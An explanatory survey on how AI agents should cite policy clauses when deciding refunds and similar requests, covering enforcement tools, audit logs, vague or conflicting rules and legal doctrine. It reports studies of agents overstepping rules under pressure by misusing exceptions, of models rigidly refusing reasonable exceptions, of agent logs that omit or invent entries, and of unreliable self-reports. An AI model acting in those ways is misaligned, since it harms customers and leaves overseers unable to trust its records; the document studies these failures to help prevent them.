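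The zeros follow from the test's design. PRIME enforced the same rules that served as the answer key, and code checked every fact exactly, so neither source of error could arise. The scores are more informative. Blocking alone scored lower than the unenforced agent because the agent often stopped before it had gathered the evidence for a stronger conclusion. Guidance recovered some of the loss by naming the checks worth running. When the agent still stopped early, automatic completion ran the remaining checks and reached 59.2, the highest score these tasks allowed. A shop that only blocks bad decisions should therefore expect more requests to end without the decision the facts support.

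Two further experiments included the remaining sources of error. In the first, a model judged some of the evidence by reading text, on 240 tasks. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions in 4.6% of tasks with guidance and 1.7% without it, because guidance prompted the agent to make more judgments and so more mistakes. Requiring a second judgment that agreed with the first cut the rate to 0.8% and added about 1.2 model calls per task. A shop would face the same problem if a model had to decide whether "it makes an odd noise" counts as reporting a fault.

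In the second experiment, the Qwen model wrote rules from an American regulation on when clinical trials must publish their results. Khosravi and Huo used 600 trials to choose one version of the rules and froze it. They then ran it with a script on 1,999 other trials and compared the output with an independent tracker. The rules produced 70 conclusions that were stronger than the tracker's. Of these, 55 involved a certificate that can extend the deadline. The rules had left out this exception, which is the same mistake as encoding 4.2 and omitting 4.3.

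Enforcement made that mistake more harmful. In 600 of the trials, the agent without enforcement reported no unsupported conclusions, mostly because it stopped at weaker conclusions. PRIME with automatic completion reported unsupported conclusions in 3.2% of these trials. It ran every check the faulty rules called for and followed those rules to the end.

### Translating clauses into conditions

A faulty rule repeats its error in every case it covers, whereas a model may misread an exception in one case and not the next. Shops may still want a model to draft the rules, since policies can run to hundreds of lines. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues warn in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) that the drafting model may omit a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They recommend checking the rules before use for coverage, meaning that every requirement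 in the policy has at least one rule, and for faithfulness, meaning that the policy supports every rule. For the refund policy, a coverage check should reveal that 4.3 has no matching rule, provided the reviewer lists the policy's exceptions as well as its main rules.

Software can help with faithfulness. In the system described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a model drafts eligibility rules from legal texts and must tag each rule with its source paragraph. Software confirms that the paragraph exists, and a separate solver later applies the rules to applicants. Because the tags link each rule to a paragraph, they also supply the citation for a notice. As with quotations, though, a genuine paragraph may not support the rule that cites it.

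*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns policies about who may use which data into rules, then writes each rule back as an English sentence. A second model call tests the meaning directly by checking whether the original sentence states that rule. This check found 26 of 31 errors and sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review. It uses only the source sentence and the two before it, so it could miss an exception elsewhere in the policy, such as clause 4.6 in the shop's policy, which limits the right in 4.2.

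*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and recommends human validation. When a reviewer struggles to encode a sentence, the policy itself may be at fault. If the shop's staff disagree about whether day 30 counts as "within 30 days", they should settle it before the software starts refusing people.

Once the shop has good rules, it can also use them to check notices written by people or older systems. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes doing this for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, by comparing the agency's stated explanation and the applicant's circumstances with encoded eligibility rules.

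### LedgerAgent

PRIME controls which conclusions an agent may report. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents that change bookings, orders and accounts. Its software copies the result of each successful lookup into a ledger and shows the ledger to the model at every turn. It never adds claims made by the customer or the model. The ledger shows a change only after the agent looks up the record again.

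Before any change takes effect, the software tests it against the ledger with hand-written checks: 10 for an airline, 12 for a retailer and 6 for a telecoms company. The software can then allow the change, return it to the agent with the rule it breaks, or block it.

In one airline task, a customer insisted on cancelling a basic-economy booking. The policy allowed cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, with travel insurance, in business class, or if the airline had cancelled a flight. The agent tried to cancel anyway. The ledger showed that none of the four conditions held, so the software blocked the call and returned the reason. When the customer asked for the exact policy citation, the agent could not give one because the software's message referred only to "airline policy". LedgerAgent enforces rules without recording which clause each one came from, so the shop would have to add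 that record to get a usable notice.

The main comparison covers three open-weight models. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed in a single run, first with a standard agent and then with LedgerAgent.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 90.8 → 76.5 |
| GLM-5 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 80.3 → 75.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 81.8 → 74.8 |

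All three models improved on the airline and retail tasks but did worse on single runs of the telecoms tasks. The share of telecoms tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose for GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 but fell for Kimi K2.5. Uddin and colleagues don't explain the single-run drop, but they report that in 98.7% of LedgerAgent's telecoms failures, the agent left out a required action, such as granting a permission or transferring the customer. A check on proposed changes can't help if the agent never proposes the required action.

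Much of the gain may come from the ledger rather than the checks. In a fourth set of 20 telehealth tasks, LedgerAgent had a ledger but no checks, and single-run success still rose for all three models. Reddy and colleagues also found that τ²-bench's retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, which leaves fewer for extra checks to catch.

Stronger models seem to gain less from enforcement. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies into rules and enforced them on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, though Gemini's airline score fell slightly. The benefit was concentrated in cases where the software blocked an action. When it blocked at least one action by a given model on a given airline task, success was 31 percentage points higher with enforcement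 than without it.

LedgerAgent's checks run only on actions that change a record, so they don't catch a refund agent that wrongly tells the customer she is too late, which only sends a message. PRIME avoids this problem because it controls the conclusion itself. The shop could get the same protection by making refusal a tool call that requires a clause and evidence, and by preventing the agent from announcing a decision in any other way.

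### PolicyGuide

Some rules govern the order of steps, and an agent can break one long before it tries to change a record. A telecoms agent, for example, may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try, and verify the result before doing anything else. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, classified the requirements in the three τ²-bench policies and found that 54% of the telecoms requirements concerned an ordered sequence, compared with under 5% for the airline and the retailer.

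PolicyGuide turns the policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a second model checks the progress of each request and gives the agent the next uncompleted step. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the share of telecoms tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose from 19% to 61%. The average across the three domains rose from 42% to 62%, although the retail gain was too small to rule out chance. Two of the researchers wrote a separate test of whether telecoms runs followed the steps in order. The share of runs with both the right result and the right order rose from 17.5% to 56.2%.

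Giving the agent the graph without the second model helped much less. On a smaller set of 40 telecoms tasks, four-run success rose only from 25% to 32.5%, and on 40 retail tasks it fell from 57.5% to 35%. Similarly, the agent that could see PRIME's routes and ledger still reported conclusions they ruled out.

PolicyGuide guides the agent but does not fully enforce the policy. A model judges whether each step is complete, and it can be wrong. The software blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the request, the change goes through. A shop using PolicyGuide would still need a check on the refund tool that blocks every unauthorized refund.

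### What enforcement costs

Most of the work is writing the rules and keeping them accurate. Reddy and colleagues raised GPT-4o mini's airline success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% with four short checks, but the checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. A refund check as inaccurate as the baggage check would turn away customers the shop owes money, with an official-looking reason. The shop should sample blocked decisions as carefully as approved ones.

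Blocking an action also doesn't tell the agent how to succeed. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same check and failed in all five runs. Someone also has to decide what happens when the checking software fails. Reddy and colleagues' checks let the action proceed after an error, which keeps the service running but leaves the decision unchecked. For refunds, sending the case to an employee seems better.

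Checks add little time or expense when ordinary code runs them. Palumbo and colleagues found that enforcement added less than 7% to the median running time of customer-service tasks and less than 4% to their cost. PolicyGuide's verifier cost about $0.40 per conversation, which matters when the conversation is about a $10 refund.

In the simplest cases, the shop may not need an agent to make the decision. Khosravi and Huo accept that a fixed script is a workable alternative when the facts sit in known fields and code can check them. The right to a refund under 4.2, 4.3 and 4.6 depends on three lookups, so a script can make that decision while the model interprets the customer's message and answers her questions. An agent is more useful when someone must first find the evidence. When each fact could be in any of three places and few checks were allowed, PRIME's agent scored 51.5, compared with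 40.3 for a script that searched in a fixed order. With twice as many checks allowed, the script scored 58.5 and the agent, which again stopped early, scored 48.8.

### Records that someone else can check

A later reviewer needs a record of the rule, the facts and the decision that she can trust. Policies change, so "clause 4.6" in a record may refer to different wording a year later. If the software stores a fingerprint of the policy text and of the encoded rules, a reviewer can recompute the fingerprints to check whether she has the right version. *Agentic process evidence* proposes a format that can include fingerprints of policy files, start and end times, and a digital signature. It also acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed record is true or includes every relevant fact.

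Including in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry makes tampering detectable. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested this on a log of 10,000 events. The method exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing only those at the last entry, which has no later entry to hold its fingerprint. Adding fingerprints of batches of entries exposed those as well. Storing the batch fingerprints outside the system also revealed forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log that are each internally consistent.

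These measures protect written records, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that they can't reveal what was never recorded. If the shop's agent logs two properly approved refunds in March, those may be the only refunds it paid, or it may also have paid a third without approval and left it out. An auditor who has only the agent's log would see the same entries and valid signatures in either case, so no method of reading the log can confirm that every refund followed the policy. That requires a record kept by someone outside the agent's control, such as a payment provider that every refund must pass through.

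Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one payment in the provider's records with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals. If the list for the hour of the payment is lost, the paper recommends a verdict of "undecidable" that names the missing record, since the payment may have been approved.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on working agents. A harness is the code that runs an agent and writes its log. The researchers made one leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 logs passed verification by the harness's own chain of fingerprints. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Gaps also arose by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, a widely used coding harness rejected a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

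Dai and colleagues detected alterations to the harness's log by keeping their own ledger of what passed between harness and model and checking each record against the other. On runs by a model they had not used before, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. On a similar set, the best model reading the logs without the ledger noticed about half the alterations while rarely flagging clean logs.

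The shop's payment provider can confirm refunds, but a refusal leaves no payment to check. For refusals, the shop would need its mail system to keep an independent list of requests received and notices sent. An auditor could then find requests that never got a decision and notices that match no record. People can be tempted to alter such records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records kept for accountability.

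### Which failures each mechanism removes

| Mechanism | Failures it removes | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses encoded as conditions in advance | Refusing under 4.2 despite 4.3; changing the rule to suit the case | A missing exception, repeated in every case; clauses such as 4.8 that resist translation |
| Facts from trusted sources only | Reliance on false claims by the customer or the agent | Errors in the source, such as a mistaken final-sale label; a model's misreading of text |
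| Blocking unjustified decisions | Decisions whose cited clause the recorded facts don't satisfy | Refusals sent as ordinary messages; agents that give up; unstated factors that decide between permitted outcomes |
| Guidance and automatic completion | Stopping before someone has checked facts that matter | Steps that the encoded policy omits; extra errors where a model judges the evidence |
| Notices generated from the record | Reasons that appear in the notice but not in the record | Incomplete justifications, if the rules accept the first sufficient ground |
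| Fingerprints, timestamps and signatures | Later changes to the policy or record that nobody notices | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| A second record by an independent writer | Actions that the agent's log omits or invents | Actions that bypass both records; false facts that both repeat |

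## What should an agent cite when the rules leave room for judgment?

A written policy can leave a decision open even when nobody disputes the facts. A clause may be vague, conflict with another clause, or give the decider a choice, or no clause may cover the case. An agent that cites a clause as if it settled the matter hides its own judgment from the person affected. What the agent should write instead depends on why the policy left the decision open.

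### A vague term

Suppose another customer wrote to the shop on day 25 to ask whether it was normal for her item to hum. Nobody replied, and on day 41 she asks for a refund. Her item was not a final sale. If her question counts as reporting a fault, clause 4.3 lifts the time limit and the shop owes her a refund. Otherwise, she is too late under clause 4.2.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he observed that a ban on vehicles in a park clearly keeps out cars, but doesn't settle whether a child may drive a toy electric one. Someone has to choose, because the people who wrote the rule never considered the case. The agent's justification should make that choice visible:

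> Clause 4.3 lifts the 30-day limit if you reported a fault within 30 days. On day 25 you asked us whether a humming noise was normal. The policy does not define "reported a fault". We read that phrase to include any message describing a possible problem, because customers often can't tell whether a noise is a fault. You have a right to a refund. If you had only asked how to switch the item on, we would have refused it under clause 4.2.

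*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, an American judge, asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping". The paper points out that asking this assumes there is one correct answer.

Models often disagree about how to apply a vague rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot replies complied with 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic published for Claude. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. These principles are much vaguer than most refund rules. One required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the models disagreed on it more than 85% of the time.

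A model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 hard questions from real court cases and put each one repeatedly to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models sometimes changed which party they named as the winner, even with randomness set as low as possible. Newer models may be more consistent, but a shop can't assume so without testing. The shop can reduce the inconsistency by saving each interpretation and giving it to the agent in later cases, much as courts follow precedent. The next customer who asks about a strange noise would then get the same answer.

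To find out which clauses need this most, the shop could use a measure from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask a varied group of people, or models playing such people, whether a policy permits each of a set of realistic cases. If a share *p* of the answers to one case is yes, then:

disagreement = 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If 24 of 30 employees thought the humming question counted as a fault report, the case would score 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. The clause's score is the average over many cases. In the full method, raters also judge whether the policy prohibits each case, since people sometimes think it does neither. Scores from simulated raters correlated with those from real people, but the researchers compared them only for university rules on speech.

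### Two clauses that conflict

A forum's moderation agent receives a complaint about a video of police officers beating a protester. Rule 7 requires moderators to remove graphic violence, and rule 9 requires them to keep posts that document events of public concern. Both rules apply to the video, so software that checked one rule at a time would accept a decision to remove it or to keep it. A notice citing only rule 7 would look sound even though it omitted rule 9.

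A policy can prevent this by ranking its rules. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails. The Spec also addresses some specific conflicts. For example, a model should be warm but shouldn't tell white lies that amount to flattery. He and colleagues cite a more drastic solution from American law, a canon (a traditional guide to interpretation) under which neither of two provisions takes effect if they were adopted together and truly contradict each other.

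The forum has not ranked rules 7 and 9, so its agent has no basis for preferring one. Suppose rule 12 lets it put a post behind a warning while a moderator reviews it. It could then write:

> Rule 7 requires us to remove this video because it shows serious injuries in close-up, but rule 9 requires us to keep it because it documents police conduct at a public protest. We have no rule for which takes priority. Under rule 12, we have put the video behind a warning until a moderator decides. We would have kept it without a warning if the injuries were not visible, and removed it if it had no connection to a public event.

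The moderator's decision should then state which rule prevails in such cases and why, so that the agent can follow it next time.

### A clause that grants discretion

The customer in the original day-41 case bought a final-sale item, so she could get a refund only under clause 4.8, which lets staff make a goodwill refund when refusing would be unreasonable.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished kinds of discretion in *The Model of Rules* (1967). A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men must use judgment and can choose wrongly, while one ordered to take any five has a free choice. Clause 4.8 contains both kinds. The customer can dispute a judgment about whether refusal would be "unreasonable", but the word "may" leaves the shop free to refuse even if she is right. The justification should therefore report the judgment and the choice separately.

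It also needs factors to weigh, and 4.8 lists none. Suppose the shop amends the clause to tell staff to consider how promptly the customer reported the fault, how serious it is, whether she knew about the final sale, and anything else she raises. A technician has confirmed that the item doesn't work. The agent could write:

> Your item was a final sale, so clause 4.6 means you have no right to a refund. Clause 4.8 lets us make a goodwill refund where refusal would be unreasonable. You reported the fault on day 12, and our technician found that the item does not work. Both count strongly in your favour. We told you on the product page that the sale was final, which counts against you, but less strongly, because we did not warn you there that the item might be faulty. You raised nothing else. We think refusal would be unreasonable, and we have chosen to make the refund. If the only fault had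 been a scratch, we would have refused.

The last sentence predicts what the agent would have done, and Karvonen and colleagues found that models have no special insight into how they would have acted. The shop should check a sample of such statements by changing the fault to a scratch and rerunning the case. The listed weights also don't rule out an unstated influence such as writing style, which only a paired-case test would reveal.

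How much detail the shop should put in clause 4.8 depends partly on how often it uses the clause. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that a precise rule takes more work to write, while a broad standard takes more work each time someone has to apply it or predict its result. Rules are therefore worth writing for situations that recur. If faulty final-sale items come back every day, the shop should decide once how to handle them and write that into a clause. An agent makes a standard easy for the shop to apply, which weakens the shop's incentive to write that clause, but customers still have to guess how the agent will decide.

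### No clause at all

A benefits agency's rule 3 counts wages, pensions and regular support from relatives as income. A claimant whose home burned down receives $4,000 from an online fundraiser, and the rules don't mention gifts from strangers.

An agent that must cite something might stretch "regular support from relatives" to cover the money, especially if a few donors were relatives. The models that He and colleagues tested generally leaned towards broad readings. Their default judgments were least like those they gave when told to follow restrictive canons, such as the one against filling in what a text omits. Reading rule 3 strictly would let the claimant keep the whole $4,000 without losing any benefit, but the agency may not have intended that either. The agent should say that there is a gap:

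> No rule covers money from a public appeal. Under rule 3, wages, pensions and regular support from relatives count as income. You received single gifts, mostly from strangers, so we have not treated the money as any of these. Rule 3 would have applied if an employer had paid you this money for work. A supervisor will decide by 14 March whether the gifts count as income. Until then, your payment will stay the same.

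The software needs a way to accept this answer. PRIME, which releases only conclusions its rules authorize, can abstain when the recorded facts authorize none. It may do so because a fact is missing or because the rules don't cover the case. The decision record should identify which, because the claimant can supply a missing payslip but only the agency can supply a missing rule.

### Choosing a clause to fit the outcome

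An agent under pressure to finish a task may look for a clause that lets it do so. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which an agent can complete its assignment only by breaking a rule. In one type of scenario, a payment needs sign-off from two people but has it from only one. Many scenarios also offer an emergency option, but the situation never meets the conditions that an internal document sets for using it.

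Twelve open-weight models broke rules found in documents in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the instructions told the agent not to stop until the work was done and the software sent it back whenever it stopped early. Under these conditions, the rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

In 99.1% of the violations under pressure, the relevant section had appeared on the agent's screen, so ignorance of the rules explains very few of them. In a sample of violations reviewed by another model, the most common method was to use an exception after the normal route was blocked. One agent noted that the documents reserved an option for "re-sending a payment the bank returned", then used it for something else.

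Lee and colleagues showed that an agent can read an exception's conditions, see that the case doesn't meet them, and use the exception anyway. They did not require the agents to cite a clause, so the study can't show that a citation requirement causes this behaviour. If an agent did have to cite something, the exception would be the obvious choice. A refund agent told to keep customers happy could use clause 4.8 in the same way, and 4.8 is broad enough to serve as a catch-all, like the general terms that platforms cite for removals.

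Enforced binding can block a false claim to an exception if software can test the exception's conditions. When the user stated the same rule in the assignment itself, violations under pressure fell from 43.6% to 8.5%, so the shop should put the limits on 4.8 in the agent's instructions as well as in the manual.

### Refusing because no clause names the exception

Models can also be too strict. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) gave 303 people and a range of models six situations in which following a policy might seem unreasonable. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in "original condition", and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. About 73% of the people would process the return, but the models usually refused. The explanation from OpenAI's o1 was that the shirt was "not being presented in its original condition".

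People also considered how far a case departed from the policy. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, while 91% would refuse one 15 miles outside. The models refused almost regardless of the distance, although Google's Gemini models were more flexible than the others. Telling models to reason under an ethical theory barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Training them on people's decisions together with their explanations worked much better. As few as 50 examples made OpenAI's models more flexible, even in unrelated situations.

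The majority view isn't always the right standard. In another situation, 79% of people would approve welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar more than the limit, but an official usually has no power to do that, however harsh the result. In the shirt case, the company can give a refund without making an exception. The clause that o1 treated as a clear rule contains a vague term, "original condition." The shirt arrived torn, so the customer is arguably returning it in that condition. An agent could cite the same clause, explain that reading and process the return.

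*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) found a similar rigidity in GPT-4o when it was given a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Precedent strongly affected its decision, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Ignoring sympathy is appropriate when an agent applies clause 4.6, but may be a mistake under clause 4.8, where the customer's circumstances can make refusal unreasonable.

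Neither study tested whether having to cite a clause makes models stricter. But the models were already strict without that requirement, so accepting only specific clauses as citations seems likely to make them stricter.

### When following a rule is unlawful

English administrative law treats this kind of rigidity as a fault. A public body may adopt a policy on how to use its discretion, but must not "fetter" that discretion by applying the policy automatically. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry could make grants towards new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could keep its policy, even one so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.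 The ministry had considered British Oxygen's case, so the company lost.

A policy that allows exceptions can still be applied too rigidly. In *Collymore* (1995), a council said it would depart from its student grants policy in exceptional cases, but it had rejected all of the some 300 appeals it received over three years. The court found that the council had applied the policy too rigidly.

These cases bind public authorities, not shops, but they suggest a simple check on any agent. If it has considered clause 4.8 hundreds of times and never made a goodwill refund, it has in effect deleted the clause. For the same reason, a list of factors should end with "anything else the customer raises", since a closed list would prevent the agent from considering something new. The doctrine applies only where the law grants discretion, so it wouldn't let an official waive a fixed income limit, even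 for someone one dollar over it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it works best | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower clauses with listed factors | Situations that recur often | The new wording changes the rule or omits a factor |
| A recorded human judgment | Vague terms and discretionary clauses | An employee approves the agent's suggestion without considering it |
| Escalation to a person | Conflicting clauses and close calls | Delays, or an agent that avoids referring cases |
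| An explicit "no rule covers this" answer | Cases the policy never anticipated | An agent that uses it to avoid difficult decisions |

Narrower wording can make interpretation much more consistent. He et al. had models rewrite five vague principles, then tested the principles with one judge model that applied twelve methods of interpretation. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when every method gives the same answer. For the principle "minimize overall threats to humanity", entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after the rewrite.

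But a rule can be wrong even if everyone reads it the same way. One original principle required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the rewritten version only forbade replies that promoted or condoned it. A neutral history of torture might break the original but would satisfy the new version. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that a shop should test a redrafted clause on difficult cases as well as asking staff whether it looks the same.

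In PRIME, a person can enter a judgment as evidence, and the software then treats it like any other recorded fact. Khosravi and Huo count a wrong judgment as a wrong fact in their error bound. That makes sense when the question is whether a noise is a fault, because a technician can check. It is harder to apply when the question is whether refusal would be unreasonable, since careful employees may disagree and no outside source can settle it. The record should therefore name the person who made the judgment and give their reasons, so that the customer has something to challenge.

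The legal scholar Eric Posner wants people to decide close calls. In a lecture quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. When a decision is that close, an employee is no more accurate than a model, but the employee can answer questions about the decision and take responsibility for it.

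The agent also needs to be able to escalate. In Unfinished-Bench, the approvers were away and the agent had no way to send them a request, so it could comply only by stopping with the work unfinished. A shop that tells its agent to finish every request should also tell it that referring a case to a person counts as finishing. The shop should track how often the agent refers cases or reports a gap, and check a sample for clauses the agent missed.

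### The case for judgment over rules

OpenAI has been moving its Model Spec further towards judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, on the grounds that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to act sensibly where instructions don't address the situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new Spec as arguing that a purely literal model fails in the cases nobody anticipated, which are where its abilities would be most useful. In the torn shirt case, for example, no sensible shop wants its policy to leave customers paying for damaged goods, and an agent that understood the policy's purpose wouldn't need a separate clause to know that.

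The same passage warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. For the refund agent, that would mean telling the shop that its policy seems to produce an unreasonable result, unless the shop has already authorized the agent to make an exception.

In March, OpenAI had also explained why capable models still need written rules. Greater intelligence doesn't settle how to trade off competing values, and people can't debate or revise a standard that exists only in the model's judgment. It added that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models act more independently. For grey areas, the Spec lists considerations to balance, such as avoiding irreversible actions, and gives worked examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so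 they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A shop writing examples for clause 4.8 should choose requests that its own staff found hard to decide.

The argument for judgment is a strong objection to blocking every decision that lacks a matching clause, because a system that did this would fail in the same unanticipated cases as a model that follows rules literally. It is a much weaker objection to asking for reasons, because an agent that relies on a policy's purpose can still state that purpose, identify the facts that make it relevant, and say whether it is applying a clause, using discretion or asking someone to fill a gap.

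## Is a sound justification enough if it was not the cause?

Suppose the shop runs the clause-removal test and finds that its agent refuses day-41 requests because of the 41 days, even though every notice cites clause 4.6 and the final-sale label. The customer's item really was a final sale, so she had no right to a refund. The shop has not obviously wronged her, and writers on law and technology disagree about cases like hers.

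### The argument for "yes"

Someone who thinks the notice is good enough could argue as follows:

1. A decision is legitimate if the rules and the facts support it.
2. Anyone can check whether they support it.
3. Nobody can check what went on in a mind, whether human or machine.
4. A justification that people can check should therefore be enough, whatever caused the decision.

There is a principled and a practical argument for accepting a sound justification that did not cause the decision, and an opponent has to answer both. In principle, if a decision is legitimate whenever the rules and facts support it, its cause is irrelevant, whether or not anyone can check it. In practice, even if the cause does matter, there may be no point in requiring an agent to report it, because the requirement protects nobody if the report can't be verified.

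The day-41 refusal is a favorable case for the argument. If the shop redid the decision with an agent that relied on 4.6, the customer would get the same refusal in the same words. She already knows which label to check, and learning that the model had refused because of the 41 days would not help her get a refund. Something similar happens in courts, where the judicial opinions that Schauer regards as partly rationalizations still bind the parties.

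### When the rules support more than one outcome

Clause 4.8 is a harder case for the argument because the same rules and facts can support either a goodwill refund or a refusal. They therefore can't explain why one customer got a refund and another in the same position did not.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get the board of supervisors' consent. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all of the roughly 80 others. Wooden laundries were a fire risk and the ordinance let the board refuse consent, so each refusal had a plausible justification. The Court still held that the city had violated the Constitution, because it had applied a neutral rule in a discriminatory way.

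McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants by the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency. The cancellation notices cited the termination clause in each grant agreement and the agency's new priorities. But two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had picked most of the grants to cancel because they associated them with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They searched for words such as "immigrant" and "gay", and asked ChatGPT whether each project related "at all" to DEI. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans because the event had affected Black civil rights. One of the employees later testified that he agreed, since the film was "focused on a singular race".

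The notices had other faults, since nobody had found that individual grantees had broken their terms, and McMahon held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. But her constitutional ruling also covers cases where the government could lawfully have withheld the money. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that even when nobody is entitled to a benefit, "there are some reasons upon which the government may not rely". Although a new administration may set new funding priorities, it may not take back a grant to punish a viewpoint.

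A defender of the argument could reply that equal treatment is one of the rules, so the rules never supported the biased decisions. The defender could then keep the premise that support makes a decision legitimate, but would have to give up the premise that anyone can check the support. Nobody could have learned from one applicant's refusal how the San Francisco board treated the others. Likewise, nobody can tell from a single refund record whether the agent would have paid a customer who wrote more formally.

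### What a reader can check

Checking a justification works best when its support is a document. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports on a ruling against the US health department over the studies it cited when inviting grant applications. A reader can find out that a cited study doesn't exist without knowing whether a person or a model invented it.

Findings of fact are harder to check later. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025), which discusses Nevada's AI-drafted benefit rulings, cites experts who warn that a court reviewing a ruling can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the AI tool misreports a witness's testimony and the referee signs the draft without noticing, the ruling may still cite the right law and appear to have evidence behind it, and the error may survive an appeal.

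### People misreport their reasons too

The practical argument depends on the claim that nobody can check what a decider was thinking. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons, which suggests that asking them is a poor way to check.

In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. Although the pairs were identical, 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and offer a plausible theory instead.

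Ben Newell and David Shanks later suggested that the shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right, preferring each new pair unless it seemed worse than their favorite so far. If so, position mattered only because it set the order of inspection, and the immediate cause of the choice was the shoppers' impression of quality, which they reported correctly.

In a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In most of the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen.

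Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its size varies. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version in Singapore, people detected 16.9% of swaps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, they detected 40.5% of altered answers. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about 10% at the time but more than half when asked afterwards, which suggests that some had noticed and kept quiet.

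Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and each saw eight swaps. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time and afterwards correctly picked out 83% of the rest. Their pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they didn't report. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

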